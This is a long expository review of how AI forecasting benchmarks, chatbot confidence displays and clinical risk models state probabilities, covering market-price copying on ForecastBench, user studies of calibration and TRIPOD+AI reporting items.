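AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had caught up with them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

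The human forecasts date from 2024, however, so the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. It accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July report, adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their numbers as news arrives. Good Judgment also doubts that every market question requires much judgment. For example, climate data can settle whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

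Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20.03 points. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, so the best individual people still have an advantage. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was in first place in another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

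On ordinary questions with public rules, the best AI systems are about level with the best people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes slightly further, saying that they now equal or beat top human forecasters. One exception he gives is AI progress, which both people and AI systems have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and AI then solved one. Repeated errors in the same direction are a sign of miscalibration.

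All these contests score forecasts against how each question was officially resolved. The scores don't distinguish a system that understands world events from one that also reads resolution criteria closely and guesses how a resolver will apply them. That extra skill is worth money to a trader, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know whether a war will end. The government would do better to decide what it counts as an end to the war and ask the AI system about that.

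### Repeating the crowd's forecast

A forecaster can also do well by copying. If a question already has a market, the price is a good forecast of how the question will settle, and an AI system can repeat that price. Its number is then not an independent judgment of the event.

ForecastBench gives entrants to its main leaderboard, the Tournament, the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from one entrant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with these prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that copying the price works because markets are accurate, but that it reveals little about a model's own ability. A system with internet access could copy more effectively by looking up a newer price.

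ForecastBench's scoring takes the market into account. For each market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the squared error of the forecast. Write q for the forecast, m for that price, and p for the share of such questions that settle yes. The expected result is

E[(q − R)² − (m − R)²] = (q − p)² − (m − p)²,

where R is 1 for a yes settlement and 0 for a no. The score is negative, which is good, only if the forecast is closer than the market to p. Suppose a market says 60% and 70% of such questions settle yes. A forecast of 68% scores 0.02² − 0.10² = −0.0096, and copying the market scores exactly zero.

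The public leaderboard hides this zero point. It converts the score to a scale called the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% gives about 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed the conversion from ForecastBench's code. If A is a forecaster's average score relative to the market and C is the market's own average squared error, then

index = 100 × [1 − √(A + C)].

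On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. Superforecasters had A = −0.0173 and Cassi's system had A = −0.0220, which gives scores of 75.6 and 76.6, matching the leaderboard. Dominus then calculated what a pure copier would score.

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown to entrants | 70.9 |
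| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

One model scored 68, but it would have scored higher by submitting the price in its prompt unchanged. A reader who saw only the score could take the model for a fairly good forecaster. Dominus tested 527 entries, including many versions of the same models, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

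Without that correction, the superforecasters and Cassi's system both beat the price. Dominus argues that testing these two on their own is fair because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute named it for being at the top of the leaderboard, and the later test includes many of the same results. A test on new questions would be fairer.

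*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company study by Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose language models. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the models added almost no information to the market price, and larger models did not add more. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with human forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions about as well as the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

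This doesn't prove that any particular entrant copied the market price. Two good forecasters will often give similar numbers, and outside teams don't publish their prompts. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The test models in the table had no internet access, so their score of 51.5 without the price doesn't show how a system that can search for news would do on a question with no market.

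The institute has openly acknowledged that seeing the price is an advantage. It told Dominus that Tournament entrants have tools and other aids, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. Under its scoring rule, a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it. Dominus accepts this and objects mainly to how other people repeat the scores. The scores are also hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August even though their forecasts had not changed. It fell because newly settled questions had been harder for the market and C had risen. Comparing Cassi's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the superforecasters were still ahead.

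ForecastBench's market scores still count only questions that have settled, which for the superforecasters is 57 of 90. Some questions stay open for years, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. A researcher who didn't want to wait could score forecasts against the current market price instead, but that would measure how closely they matched the crowd's opinion. If the price were 10% and the true chance 4%, a forecaster who said 4% would be penalised, and one who copied the price would get a perfect score.

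### If A happens, and if someone makes A happen

Many people who consult a forecaster want to know what would follow from a decision. They can ask a conditional question, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins the next election. Prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions, partly because they have to return everyone's money if the condition is never met, but an AI system will answer as many as a user asks.

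Alexander, who spoke with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully grasp the concept. The experts thought that current systems were still behind top superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a new test. The parity results therefore don't yet extend to conditional questions. Checking the answers is also slow because only forecasts whose condition comes true can be scored, much as courts can observe rearrest before trial only for defendants whom a judge released.

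Even an accurate answer may not be the one the user needs. The probability of B given A describes the cases in which A happens, and these may differ from the other cases in ways that have nothing to do with A's effects. Doctors face the same difficulty in judging a treatment when the patients who received it were sicker to begin with. Alexander's example is an American election in which voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad. A bad economy the following year is then more likely given a Democratic win, even if the win does no harm.

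The table gives invented figures for 100 possible futures. In these futures, the economy at the time of the election affects both the result and the economy in the following year, but the winner has no effect on the economy.

| | Economy weak at the election | Economy strong at the election | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats win | 40, of which 24 have a bad economy next year | 20, of which 4 do | 60, of which 28 do (47%) |
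| Republicans win | 10, of which 6 do | 30, of which 6 do | 40, of which 12 do (30%) |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give a 47% chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win and 30% if the Republicans win. A voter would be wrong to take the 17-point difference as the effect of electing Democrats. That effect is zero, because the risk is 60% if the economy was weak and 20% if it was strong, whoever wins.

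The comparison within columns suggests a way to estimate effects. If Z is the state of the economy at the election, the effect of A on B is

Σ P(Z = z) · [P(B | A, Z = z) − P(B | not A, Z = z)],

where the sum runs over the possible values of Z. As with estimates of untreated risk in medicine, this is correct only if Z includes everything that influences both A and B. The experts told Alexander that an AI system could answer a causal question in this way, by combining many conditional forecasts. With ten yes-or-no factors there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which would be an absurd request to make of a person but costs an AI system only some computing time. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

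More combinations don't guarantee a better answer. One of the factors, such as a new tax law, could itself be a result of the election, and including it would remove part of the effect the system was supposed to measure. All 1,024 forecasts also come from the same system, and at most one of the combinations will occur, so a wrong estimate of the effect could pass any check against real events.

The Forecasting Research Institute tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which players build up rival countries over many centuries. Researchers can return to a saved game, change a single decision and play on as many times as they like, so they can count how often B follows when they impose A and when they prevent it. A game is easier to predict than the real world, but Alexander hopes that accuracy will fall by a similar amount in both as questions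 go from ordinary to conditional to causal. If so, the game would give at least a first estimate of how much to trust an AI system's advice about a decision.

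## What do users take the number to mean, and does it help them decide?

A government with a well-calibrated war forecast still has to interpret the number and act on it, as does a doctor with a risk score or a student with a chatbot's answer. People may misread the number even if it is accurate for the event it refers to, or understand it but decide badly because they combine it wrongly with what they already know.

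### Four readings of "85% confident"

Most experiments with users measure how much they trust an AI system or how often they follow it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, also asked what people thought the number meant. In March 2025 they interviewed eight people in the United States, aged 16 to 29, who used AI tools at least once a week. Each interviewee looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. One version put a confidence of 85% beside the first reply and 30% beside the second.

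All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure described. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the source the chatbot cited. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

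These readings can differ widely. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. On average, nine of the claims will be right, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An answer that follows its source perfectly is also still wrong if the source is wrong.

Eight interviews can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users about how they check answers, and ran an experiment with 5,151 people that measured trust and perceived accuracy. Neither these studies nor the other user experiments described here asked which event people had in mind. AI confidence therefore has no equivalent of the 2005 rain survey, which counted how many people chose each reading, so we don't know how many users hold each view or whether experts and the public differ. We also don't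 know how much a wrong reading changes what people do. For example, a user who thinks the chatbot has already checked its answer may skip a check that matters.

The interviews also suggest that some users judge a confidence number by a single outcome. Asked about a confident answer that turned out to be wrong, a 17-year-old said, "I'll be very mad", and expected to give up using AI. This user would probably soon abandon even a perfectly calibrated chatbot, because one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be wrong, and someone who gets ten of them has a 65% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

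In the large experiment, confidence figures and sources had a small effect on how people first judged an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. That is reasonable for a single answer, because people don't need a probability once they know the outcome. The result leaves open whether people would learn to use the numbers better over many answers.

### The method that a number implies

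The interviewee who assumed that the chatbot had checked its answer thought the number reflected that work. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that the public hears experts' probabilities in much the same way. AI researchers sometimes say that there is a 20% chance of AI killing everyone, and some of their defenders reply that such a number only reports how strongly the speaker believes something. But because most of the probabilities that people meet in daily life, such as rain forecasts, the odds of surviving an operation and poll results, come from an established procedure, listeners assume that the expert's 20% does too.

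Valentine compares this with a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits that the figure was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser sincerely believed the figure, because the client had relied on it as if it had been calculated.

Valentine suggests four ways for experts to avoid this, none of them fully satisfactory. They can explain that no good model exists before giving a number, but people who quote them rarely include the explanation. They can say "a small but serious chance", which leaves out the estimate. They can cite a survey of researchers instead of their own view, or decline to give a number, which conveys very little.

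This argument is plausible, though it rests on everyday examples rather than survey data. It probably applies even more strongly to chatbots, because a percentage from a computer looks like the result of a calculation. Users who wrongly assume that someone has tested a chatbot's percentages will give them more weight than the evidence supports.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

Chatbots usually give no number at all, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well they do this. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The study compared these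 estimates with the models' own confidence, which the participants never saw. It measured that confidence by the token probability of the chosen option for multiple choice and by P(True) for trivia.

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated how often the models were right, but the size of that overestimate depends on the questions. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, and on these GPT-3.5 answered 55% correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too optimistic on such a hard set. The AUROC figures are better evidence that the explanations left something out, because they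 don't depend on the overall share of right answers.

For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanations. These began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates rose with the certainty expressed. The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

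Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the cases where it did, such as those pairing an unsure explanation with low confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But when people chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they were no more accurate, because they could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know the right answer themselves. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

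*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), published before chatbots were common, similarly concluded that showing an AI system's confidence could help people trust it at the right moments. But better decisions might depend on whether the person knew something that could make up for the system's errors.

Expressing confidence in words also creates a translation problem, because models and people can attach different numbers to the same word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 language models gave for eleven expressions with pooled answers from 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order, but the models' numbers were generally higher. The models put "possible" at about 51%. People averaged 37%, but they were split between answers near zero and answers near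 50%. People were also inconsistent about opposites. Their average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%, while the models' add up to about 96%.

If a model describes a 51% chance as "possible", an average reader will understand something closer to 37%. In the main test, models interpreted words, and they might use the same words differently in their own answers. Most were fairly consistent, though, when converting a number to a word and back.

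### Marking doubtful words, steps or whole answers

A single percentage can't show which parts of a long answer are reliable and which are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty. The 192 participants had university degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of fixed replies from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw either doubtful words shaded red, a diagram of the model's reasoning with a percentage for each step, or one percentage for the whole reply.

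| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Single words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| The whole reply | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, although half the replies were wrong and a warning should have made them agree less. The diagram made people less sure of their own answers, yet they checked less. They clicked on a link in 31.8% of cases and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for the group without uncertainty information.

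Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the reply without looking elsewhere. It may also have given the impression that someone had already checked the reply. Checking less seems to have done little harm here, since accuracy hardly differed, but the questions were so hard that even careful searching often failed. One participant who reported verifying everything got only half of the questions right.

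The three displays also showed different quantities. The shading came from token probabilities, while the percentages for steps and whole replies were verbal confidence. Red shading on "physician" might therefore mean only that the model could have written "doctor". The researchers considered the differences realistic, because each level of detail has its own usual method. But the experiment can't separate the effect of more detail from the effect of a different kind of number. It also didn't establish what participants thought the red meant.

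### Confidence that is too high or too low

People often turn a confidence number into a personal cutoff. In comments collected for *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), one participant became very sceptical when the model's confidence was below 50%, another started investigating below 45%, and a third was comfortable with anything above 40%. Cutoffs like these mislead people if the numbers are inflated or deflated.

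Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI system's advice. Accuracy improved by 20% when the system's confidence scores were well calibrated and by only 2% when they were not. People tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject correct advice given with low confidence. But calibration alone would not be enough to produce this benefit, because a score that never varied could also be calibrated.

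*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of an AI system's average stated confidence. Its 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw the system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

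| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Confidence that was ten points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit. Only 12 of the 42 people using the underconfident system noticed the error, as did 11 of the 42 using the overconfident one. Most thought the confidence level was about right, and the three groups trusted their systems equally.

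In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on the practice tasks. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. They also lost trust in the system's answers, which were as accurate as before, although they could in principle have corrected the confidence figures by subtracting or adding ten points. For the overconfident system, trust in its predictions averaged 4.4, compared with 5.2 without the warning. People followed less bad advice but also rejected more good advice, and their final results were not significantly better, which suggests that warning users about a bad number is a poor substitute for correcting it.

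### When a calibrated number is the wrong aid

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated probability can lead a rational user to worse decisions than the available information allows, even if the user understands it. This can happen because the user has other evidence. A doctor examines the patient, while the AI system may see only the medical record. If the system gives a 50% probability of a disease, half of all patients with that score have it, but the doctor needs to know the proportion among those who also look ill, which may be quite different.

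The table uses invented figures that follow a pattern from their proof. It covers 600 patients, 100 in each filled cell, and gives the number who would benefit from a treatment.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | no patients |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI system is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 300 patients with a score of 40%, 120 would benefit. The doctor's confidence is sensible too, since the share of patients who would benefit rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as the doctor becomes more confident. But when the doctor is highly confident, patients with an AI score of 40% are much more likely to benefit than those with a score of 50%.

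Something like this could happen if an old scar on an X-ray misled both the doctor and the AI system. The scar would raise the AI score to 50% and make the doctor confident for a bad reason. If the score is only 40%, there is probably no scar, and the doctor's confidence probably comes from something else, such as the patient's account, which may be better evidence.

Suppose treating a patient who would benefit is as good a decision as not treating one who wouldn't. The best policy is to treat the three groups in which 80 would benefit, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But this policy requires a doctor to treat the patients they are highly confident about when the AI's score is 40% and not when it is 50%, which most people would find absurd. A doctor who never lets higher confidence count against treatment can get at most 420 decisions right, by treating all the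 high-confidence patients and the medium-confidence patients with a score of 50%. That is still better than the 360 that either the AI or the doctor could get right alone, by treating only when the AI's score is above 50% or only when the doctor's confidence is high.

To avoid such reversals, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition called human-alignment. Write b for the AI system's confidence, h for the user's own confidence, and Y = 1 if the patient would benefit. The condition is that

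P(Y = 1 | b, h) ≤ P(Y = 1 | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′.

The condition is that the event never becomes less frequent when either the AI or the user becomes more confident and the other becomes no less confident. The table violates this condition twice, once when the AI's score rises from 40% to 50% for a confident doctor's patients, and once when the doctor's confidence rises from medium to high at an AI score of 50%. If the condition holds, a user can follow an intuitive policy, giving more weight to higher confidence, and still make the best possible decisions. If no violation is larger than ε, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, some intuitive policy comes within 2.5ε of the best average result.

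One way to achieve this is to multicalibrate the AI system for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the doctor would first record an opinion. If the doctor was highly confident, the system would then replace its 40% with 80% and its 50% with 20%, and treating everyone above 50% would give all 480 right decisions. The new number has a narrower reference class, because it describes patients with a certain record and a certain level of confidence from the doctor. Developers would need data on doctors' confidence to calculate it, and doctors would have to record their opinions before seeing it.

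Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in 15,063 predictions that 471 people made with AI advice. The people judged paintings, photographs of cities, possible sarcasm and strangers' incomes. As the theory assumes, they moved more strongly towards a yes when the AI's confidence in a yes was higher, whatever their own confidence. They outperformed the AI only on the city photographs, where the alignment condition almost held. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways.

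### Testing alignment with cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, therefore built a game that let them control alignment. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red. They then saw an AI system's probability of red and could change their guess. Each played 24 rounds and earned £0.12 for every point. Of the 703 participants, 302 supplied the data for adjusting the AI's numbers in one version of the game.

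The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated in three versions of the game, which differed only in how the game selected the 21 cards. The first version selected them without bias. The second exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number, so people tended to see extra red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's probability implied. The third did the reverse, showing too few red cards in that situation, so people's own evidence was misleading. The largest violation of the alignment condition was 0.06 in the unbiased version, 0.10 in the exaggerated one and 0.20 in the misleading one.

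Among people whose first guess was not the best one, the share who switched to the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two better-aligned versions than in the misleading one. Some of that difference may come from the cards themselves, because people who saw misleading cards had good reason to keep a bad guess, however well the AI's number fitted their own confidence.

A fourth version is a cleaner test because it kept the misleading cards and changed only the AI's numbers, using multicalibration. This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12. People then made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for an improvement was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Alignment therefore seems to matter, but this practical method of improving it had a small effect. Alignment may also help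 over time, since *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment lets people learn more efficiently how best to use an AI system's advice.

### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, also start from the user's decision, but they change what a language model writes. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts of their own. A doctor might read a model's clinical note and later have to judge which illness the patient has. Let z be the text, x the later question and f(x, z) the probabilities that the reader gives to the possible answers. In one version of the definition, whenever the reader's top answer has a probability of β, it must be right with that frequency:

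P(top answer is right | top probability in f(x, z) = β) = β.

The training has two steps. In the first, the model writes many responses to the same request, and another language model summarises them in one paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the responses name one band and 5% name another, the summary reports both with suitable confidence. The original model then learns to write such summaries directly. At this stage, the confidence reflects only agreement among the sampled responses.

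The second step ties the confidence to correct answers. A reader, which can be another language model standing in for a person, uses the text to answer a related question whose answer is known. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the first is right in 60% of such cases. A text that leads readers to give it 60% earns an average of

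0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67,

while one that leads them to give it 90% earns

0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.98.

The model therefore does best when its readers end up with the true frequencies.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in this way. It was about as accurate as versions trained for factual accuracy and significantly better calibrated, whether the readers were people or language models. The improvement carried over to scientific questions, medical questions and biographies, none of which were part of its training.

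This approach deals directly with readers who misjudge confidence, but it makes calibration depend on who is reading. Suppose most readers add ten points to every figure. A model calibrated for them would have to write "60%" beside claims that are right 70% of the time, and someone who took the figure literally would underestimate the claims' accuracy by ten points. One text usually has many readers, so it can't be calibrated for all of them unless they interpret it the same way.

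### Overstating confidence on purpose

A false confidence number might sometimes lead to better decisions than a true one. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on the tasks with paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which was roughly calibrated. In an initial study, participants changed their response after seeing the advice in only about half of the cases, and often by too little.

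The researchers trained a small neural network to predict how people respond to advice. They then used it to find the transformation of the stated confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. For a confidence p in the recommended answer, the transformation has the form

ln(odds shown) = k × ln(odds of p) + c,

where the odds are p / (1 − p). With k = 1 and c = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and nothing appears below 73%. The recommended answer stays the same, and only the confidence changes.

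The researchers recruited 50 new participants for each task and gave some the original confidence and others the inflated one. Final accuracy was higher with inflated confidence on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the experiment in the UK with two of the tasks, inflated confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

A simple calculation shows when this should work. On a yes-or-no question, if a person and an AI system disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose inflated confidence makes people switch to the AI's answer in n more of these cases, and the AI is right in a share p of them. They gain np right answers and lose n(1 − p), a net change of

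n(2p − 1).

This is positive if the AI is right in more than half of the extra cases. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people without advice were right about 64% of the time, so following the advice more often was very likely to help. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, overconfidence led people to accept more bad advice, and they gained less from the advice. The UK result is good evidence that people can give too little weight to an adviser who is better than they are, but it doesn't show that exaggeration helps in general.

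Inflated numbers also do harm when a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains. Suppose that acting on a correct recommendation gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 3, so acting is worthwhile only above 75%. A user who sees 80% will act and expect to gain 0.2 points. If the true figure is 60%, the user loses 0.6 points on average. The inflation was designed to improve average accuracy, and a user with different stakes cannot undo it without knowing it is there.

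Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. The method may also stop working once people find out about it, since the participants whom Li and colleagues told about overconfidence lost trust in the answers as well as the numbers. A more honest way to get people to follow a better adviser would be to tell them how often it is right when it disagrees with them, which the experiment didn't try.

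## How can a number state what it refers to?

Weather forecasters publish a definition of their number. The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* names the event, the place and the period, and explicitly rules out reading a 40% chance of rain as rain over 40% of the area or for 40% of the time. A "9%" on a doctor's screen or "90% sure" under a chatbot's answer comes with no such definition, but the systems' makers could supply one.

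### One sentence for the whole target

The event, population, time limit, conditions and judge fit into a single sentence, along with the evidence that the number is right:

> If *the conditions* hold, about *this many* of 100 *members of the population* will have *the event* within *the time limit*, according to *the judge*. In a test on *these data*, *this share* had the event.

Expressing the number as cases out of 100 shows that it describes a group. For a clinical model, van Geloven and colleagues also include the moment of the prediction, such as the start of dialysis, because the time limit is counted from that moment.

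The three examples below use invented test results. The first is a heart score that developers built as they built QRISK3, from people who weren't taking a statin at the start, some of whom took one later. The screen says "Ten-year risk: 9%". In full, that would be:

> Of 100 people who get this score today and are not taking a statin, about 9 will have a heart attack or stroke recorded in their medical records within ten years. This assumes that doctors prescribe statins as often as they did in the original data. In a test on 20,000 such people, 9.3% had one.

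A doctor deciding whether to offer a statin can now see that 9% is the wrong number to use, because it includes people whom statins protected. The condition specifies only one treatment, although patients may also start blood-pressure drugs or a diet. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that developers choose explicitly how to handle each treatment and count most as part of usual care. The sentence then has to name only the treatment the decision is about.

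A chatbot's "90% sure" changes more:

> When this model answers short factual questions without searching the web, about 75 of every 100 answers it marks "90% sure" match the answer key. In an October 2026 test of 5,000 such answers, 74.6% matched.

The model generated the original 90 as text, while the 75 that replaces it is a frequency someone counted in a test. The test needs a date because developers keep changing their models, even though an answer to a factual question has no time limit. If nobody has run a test, an honest version would be "The model generated this figure as text, and nobody has checked it on questions like yours."

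An AI forecast is the easiest to complete, because the question's resolution criteria already supply the event, the deadline and the judge. The earlier "India–Pakistan conflict: 5%" becomes:

> About 5 of every 100 questions that get this forecast settle yes. Of 400 settled questions with this forecast, 5.5% settled yes. Whatever the two governments do in the meantime, this question will settle yes if the platform rules that fighting between India and Pakistan caused at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel, including at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September 2025.

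Some percentages aren't probabilities. Suppose software for detecting AI-written text shows "40%" beside a student's essay. A teacher could take this as a 40% chance that the student used AI. If the figure is a share of the text, an accurate label would be "The software classified 40 of this essay's 100 sentences as AI-written". The chance that the student used AI is a separate quantity, which depends on how often the software misclassifies sentences that people wrote and on how many students use AI.

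### What sixteen dialysis models left out

Published models often lack the information needed to say what their numbers refer to. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 16 models for predicting how long dialysis patients will live. Many of these patients later receive a kidney transplant, and any analysis has to account for these transplants in some way.

The last column of the table shows how much the choice matters. It gives the ten-year risk of death for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, based on the Dutch patients described earlier. The figures don't come from the 16 models.

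| What the developers did about later transplants | Models | Ten-year risk in the Dutch data |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped following patients at transplant | 5 | 59–62% |
| Counted deaths after transplant too | 3 | 43% |
| Left out everyone who later had a transplant | 3 | About 87% |
| Didn't say | 5 | Unknown |

The 87% comes from the earlier breakdown of 100 such patients. Removing the 61 who received a transplant leaves 39, of whom 34 died. The figure is so high because the developers removed patients for something that happened after the prediction, and a patient must survive long enough to receive a transplant. A doctor can't use such a model for a new patient, since nobody knows on the first day of dialysis who will get a kidney.

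The target of the five models in the first row was untreated risk, though their developers apparently did not choose it. None of the five papers explained how stopping at transplant affected the meaning of the risk, or discussed what it assumes about the patients who received transplants. Van Geloven and colleagues conclude that the papers on the five models in the last row give "risk numbers that cannot be interpreted".

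They attribute such gaps to a habit of treating these choices as technical details. TRIPOD 2015, the reporting guideline of the time, had only one item that applied, which was to describe the treatments that patients received, "if relevant".

### What a reporting guideline requires

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced that guideline with a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, whether they use traditional statistics or machine learning. Reviews of prediction models have repeatedly found that papers leave out key details, and researchers published at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models in the first year of the pandemic alone.

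The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) gives the full wording and explains each item. Together, the items cover every part of the sentence above.

| Part of the sentence | Wording of the checklist |
|---|---|
| Event and time limit | "Clearly define the outcome that is being predicted and the time horizon" |
| Population | "Describe the target population and the intended purpose of the prediction model" |
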